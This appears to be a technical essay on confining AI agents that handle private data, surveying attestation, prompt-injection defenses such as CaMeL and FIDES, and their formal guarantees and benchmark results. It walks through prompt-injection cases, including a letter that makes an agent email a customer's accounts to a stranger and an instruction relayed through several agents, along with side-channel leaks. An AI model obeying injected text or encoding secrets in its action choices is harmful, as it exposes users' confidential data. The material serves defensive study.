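She can also rely on a contract that forbids the operator from keeping or sharing her data. That may well deter a company with a reputation to lose, but the penalties apply only after a breach, and she is unlikely to find out about one.

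### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, she can check which program the remote machine is running before she sends anything. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026), in *Cerisier*, work through an example that, applied to a tax program, goes like this:

1. The operator's software loads the tax program and has the processor turn it into an enclave, a program whose memory nothing else on the machine can reach.
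2. The processor gives the enclave a pair of keys tied to its identity, which combines a hash (a short fingerprint) of its code with details of the system.
3. The enclave calculates the result and signs it.
4. The client checks that the key belongs to the program it expected and that the signature is valid.

Here the client and the enclave share a machine. For a remote client, the hardware uses its built-in key to sign a certificate of the enclave's identity. The client has to trust the hardware and its firmware, but not the operator's operating system.

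Rousseau and colleagues proved, in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), that the client in their example never accepts a wrong result, whatever the operator's code does. The example's inputs are public, so the proof covers the correctness of results but not secrecy. To keep the customer's accounts secret, her client would have to check the certificate and then encrypt the accounts so that only the enclave could read them.

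KeyKOS and EROS customers also had to check that they were dealing with something genuine, but they learned something different from the answer:

| | Factory or constructor test | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Trusted software on a system the customer already relies on | Hardware in the operator's possession |
| What she learns | Whether the program starts with a way to send data out | Which code is running |
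| Must someone examine the program's code? | No | Yes |
| What she has to trust | The kernel and the factory or constructor | The hardware, its firmware and its signing key |

A tax program that sends its input to its author can have a valid certificate. The customer, or someone she trusts, therefore has to examine the code behind the hash, and again after every update. In principle, an operator could avoid this by running a factory on a small attested kernel. The customer would check the hash of that system once, and the factory would report whether the tax program had any holes.

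Attestation has other limits because the operator has physical possession of the processor. If he extracts its signing key, he can issue a certificate for any code. He also carries the enclave's messages, so a dishonest program inside can signal to him through their size and timing. Formal work on attestation is also at an early stage. According to Rousseau and colleagues, earlier proofs covered only one component at a time, such as the cryptography. Their own proofs cover a simplified model of a processor with hardware capabilities, and only attestation within one machine.

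### A confined reader and an email tool

Lampson's exception lets a confined program return anything to its caller. This is safe if the caller treats the result only as data. A language model receives the customer's request and the tools' results as text, and it may follow an instruction in a result. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

Suppose the customer asks her agent to go through this month's letters and email her accountant a list of the ones about tax. The document reader runs in a container with no network access and can read her letters and her accounts. The email tool can send email to anyone.

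1. One letter, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the assistant to email the year's accounts to a certain address for verification.
2. The model calls the reader, which returns the text of the letter.
3. The model follows the stranger's sentence. It calls the reader again to get the accounts, then calls the email tool with the accounts and the stranger's address.
4. The email tool sends the message.

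The reader has passed data only to its caller, so it is still confined in Lampson's sense. A malicious reader could cause the same leak by adding the sentence to an innocent letter. The reader has no permission to send email, but in Miller and Shapiro's terms it has the authority to do so through the model. The EROS proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover links that the customer provides, and here her agent provides one.

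Each tool is harmless on its own. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, use the same pair, a file reader and an email sender, to illustrate an attack they call capability chaining. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a demonstration on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A stranger posted in a public project, requesting information from a private one, and an agent with access to both published the information. The article also describes a leak with no attacker, in which an agent answering email tells one colleague the sales figures that another sent in confidence.

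Restricting the email tool's container doesn't help much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can cause the data to be sent in a plausible message.

### Taking the email tool away

The customer could treat the model as part of the untrusted program and confine it together with its tools. The email tool is then a hole, so the agent has to work without it. This is fine if she only wants to see the list on her screen and trusts whoever runs the model.

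A less drastic version removes the tool partway through. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) calls this a fence and uses Isabelle/HOL to prove when it works. He compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but a model that never obeys injected instructions. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also learn from the reference agent.

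The agent must lose the email tool no later than the moment it reads the letter, and it must never get the tool back while the letter is in its context. If the agent reads the letter and then the accounts before losing the tool, the model can email the accounts while it still has the tool. If the agent loses the tool after reading the letter but before reading the accounts, the model can still use the time in between to send anything retained from an earlier session.

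Dongol's theorem covers any plan and any injected text, as long as each injection triggers a single tool call and the secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. It doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the model's requests, so it applies better to text injected through a stranger's letter than to a malicious tool that reads those requests.

With a fence, the agent can't email the accountant after reading the letters. The customer could approve the email herself, but she has to approve the exact text and recipient, because an injected call can use an approval for "the next email" to send the accounts instead. Then nothing else goes out, though Dongol found that the email's timing can still reveal whether a secret matches the approved text. People who have to approve many messages also tend to stop reading them.

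### Planning before reading

The agent can keep the email tool if the model that chooses its actions never sees the emails. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

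A privileged model reads only the customer's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. In this case the plan would fetch the letters, use a quarantined model to list the ones that concern tax, and email the list to the accountant. An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan. The quarantined model reads the letters but has no tools. If it follows the stranger's sentence, it can return a wrong list, but it can't add a step that sends the accounts.

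A fixed plan isn't enough if the data in it can change. If the customer had asked the agent to find the accountant's address in a letter, the stranger could have substituted his own. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but holding one doesn't let a program do anything. They are labels on data, more like Secret and Unclassified than like Dennis and Van Horn's references.

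CaMeL thus guarantees that tool calls follow a plan based on the customer's request and that each call satisfies its policy. Debenedetti and colleagues left a formal proof to future work.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the model can choose each action after seeing earlier results. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers. Anything the agent derives from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people permitted to read every piece may read the result.

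When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can have a quarantined model extract something from it, if necessary in a fixed form such as yes or no. Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two checks:

- *Integrity.* A call with consequences must not depend on untrusted data, although the policy may make exceptions, such as for the body of a message.
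- *Confidentiality.* Everyone who would receive the data must be a permitted reader.

If only the customer and her accountant may read the accounts, the confidentiality check stops the email to the stranger even when the model has followed his instruction.

### Task success and cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attackers' goals. Using the model GPT-4o without any protection, a basic agent carried out 152 injected instructions. With the checks on, neither the basic agent nor FIDES carried out any that broke the policies. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

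| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES reduced average task success across the four settings from about 84 percent to 50. A stronger model, o1, narrowed the gap because it was better at working with variables. Some failures are inherent in the task, as when the model must pay a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file. Each question to the quarantined model also adds a turn, which takes time and computation.

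*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs with each model. With them off, it completed about twice as many, but some injections succeeded.

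About two-thirds of the banking attacks required a tool call that the plan would never contain, so planning first was normally enough to stop them. In one exception, the task was to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a plan that could call whichever tool the file named, which gave the attacker back the control the design was supposed to remove.

### Flaws in the tracking

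Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. Here is a version of their example with the customer's income as the secret:

```
rich = True
modest = True
if income > 100000: modest = False
if modest: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If her income is above 100,000, the third line changes `modest`, and CaMeL marks that variable as secret. The fourth line then does nothing. CaMeL marks a variable only when the plan actually assigns a value to it, so `rich` stays public and the email goes out. If her income is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The recipient learns whether her income is above 100,000, although no secret value reached the email tool. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

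The privileged model writes the plan before anyone reads a stranger's letter, so the letter normally can't put such lines into it. The flaw matters more if the privileged model itself is malicious. CaMeL also reruns failed plans in a loop that its tags don't cover. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues' own system propagates labels through every step of a small programming language. They proved in the proof assistant Lean that it satisfies a form of noninterference that still lets a program leak information by whether it finishes. Plans may explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted, but this doesn't make secret data public. An agent built on the system completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies did, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the customer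 had asked the agent to make the payment specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

Another problem appears when a tool is an agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the summary as part of the user's instructions. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

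Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents, and 0.0 percent with the repair. The repair also reduced task success, though only modestly for the strongest models.

The policies can be wrong as well. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, points out that with detailed policies, the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being written correctly. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plans against rules before any tool runs, so an unsafe plan fails without side effects and the model can try to repair it. In *APPA* (2026), a call that fails an overridable requirement can proceed only after an explicit ruling that covers it, which makes exceptions visible but still requires someone to judge them.

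### Who writes the labels

Microsoft has started to send such labels over MCP, in fields that the protocol reserves for extra information. GitHub's tool server can label data from public projects as untrusted and data from private projects as private. GitHub's command-line agent can enforce policies on some of that server's tools, but this support is experimental and doesn't extend to other MCP servers. Microsoft (2026) also includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature.

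Labels from GitHub's server are useful to a customer who trusts GitHub. But a malicious document reader could label its own output as trusted, so the client has to assign the labels itself when it doesn't trust the server. Microsoft suggests cautious defaults, such as treating results from any tool that reaches the outside world as untrusted. That default doesn't cover a malicious reader in a container, which doesn't reach the outside world, so the client should treat everything the reader returns as untrusted too.

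### "Data confinement" and noninterference

Acharya and Gupta's framework, from April 2026, defines a property called data confinement for agents that use MCP. It groups servers into trust domains and gives data security levels. In slightly simplified notation, whenever data d moves from one domain to another domain D,

level(d) ⊑ level(D), or someone has explicitly authorized the release,

where ⊑ means "may flow to". If the customer's accounts have a higher level than the email server's domain, the stranger's email violates the property.

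Noninterference is stricter because it concerns everything an observer can see. Suppose the agent reads her accounts and contacts a debt adviser's booking server only if she is close to bankruptcy. The request contains nothing from the accounts, so a check on labelled arguments would allow it. But the adviser still learns about her finances by receiving the request, which noninterference would forbid unless the policy permitted it.

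The framework could catch this if it counted the model's decision as data derived from the accounts. Acharya and Gupta propose tracking information through the model's reasoning, but they say detailed tracking is intractable and list it as an open problem. They have not implemented the framework, and it does not cover attacks that work inside the model. Data confinement is therefore a reasonable requirement for the contents of messages, but it is weaker than Lampson's confinement.

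### Leaks through the choice of action

FIDES has the same gap, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. It guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secrets don't directly affect public data through any given sequence of tool calls. It doesn't hide which sequence the agent chose, and its model doesn't cover timing or message sizes.

They considered noninterference too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after the agent had read a secret. That seriously limits a model that chooses each action after seeing earlier results. If the plan is complete before the agent reads any secrets, a later call depends on those secrets only where the plan branches on them, so Garby and colleagues could require noninterference and still let the agent complete many tasks.

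Dongol objects to noninterference for another reason. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free must reveal something about her calendar, which noninterference would prohibit unless an exception were made. His comparison with a reference agent allows this disclosure and any other leak the plan permits, so the customer still has to decide whether the plan reveals too much.

Choices can carry a lot of data. Suppose the agent sorts 200 letters into four folders on a remote file server, and a quarantined model chooses each folder. Each choice carries up to two bits, so the whole job can carry 400 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. If the quarantined model sees the key along with the letters, an injected instruction can make it encode the key in its choice of folders. The agent can prevent this by never giving the quarantined model secrets it doesn't need for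 its task.

Refused calls can leak data too. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent with two models and tagged data is secure against every attack in his threat model as long as outsiders see only the calls that succeed. If they can also see the requests the policy blocks, for instance in an error log, the agent leaks data.
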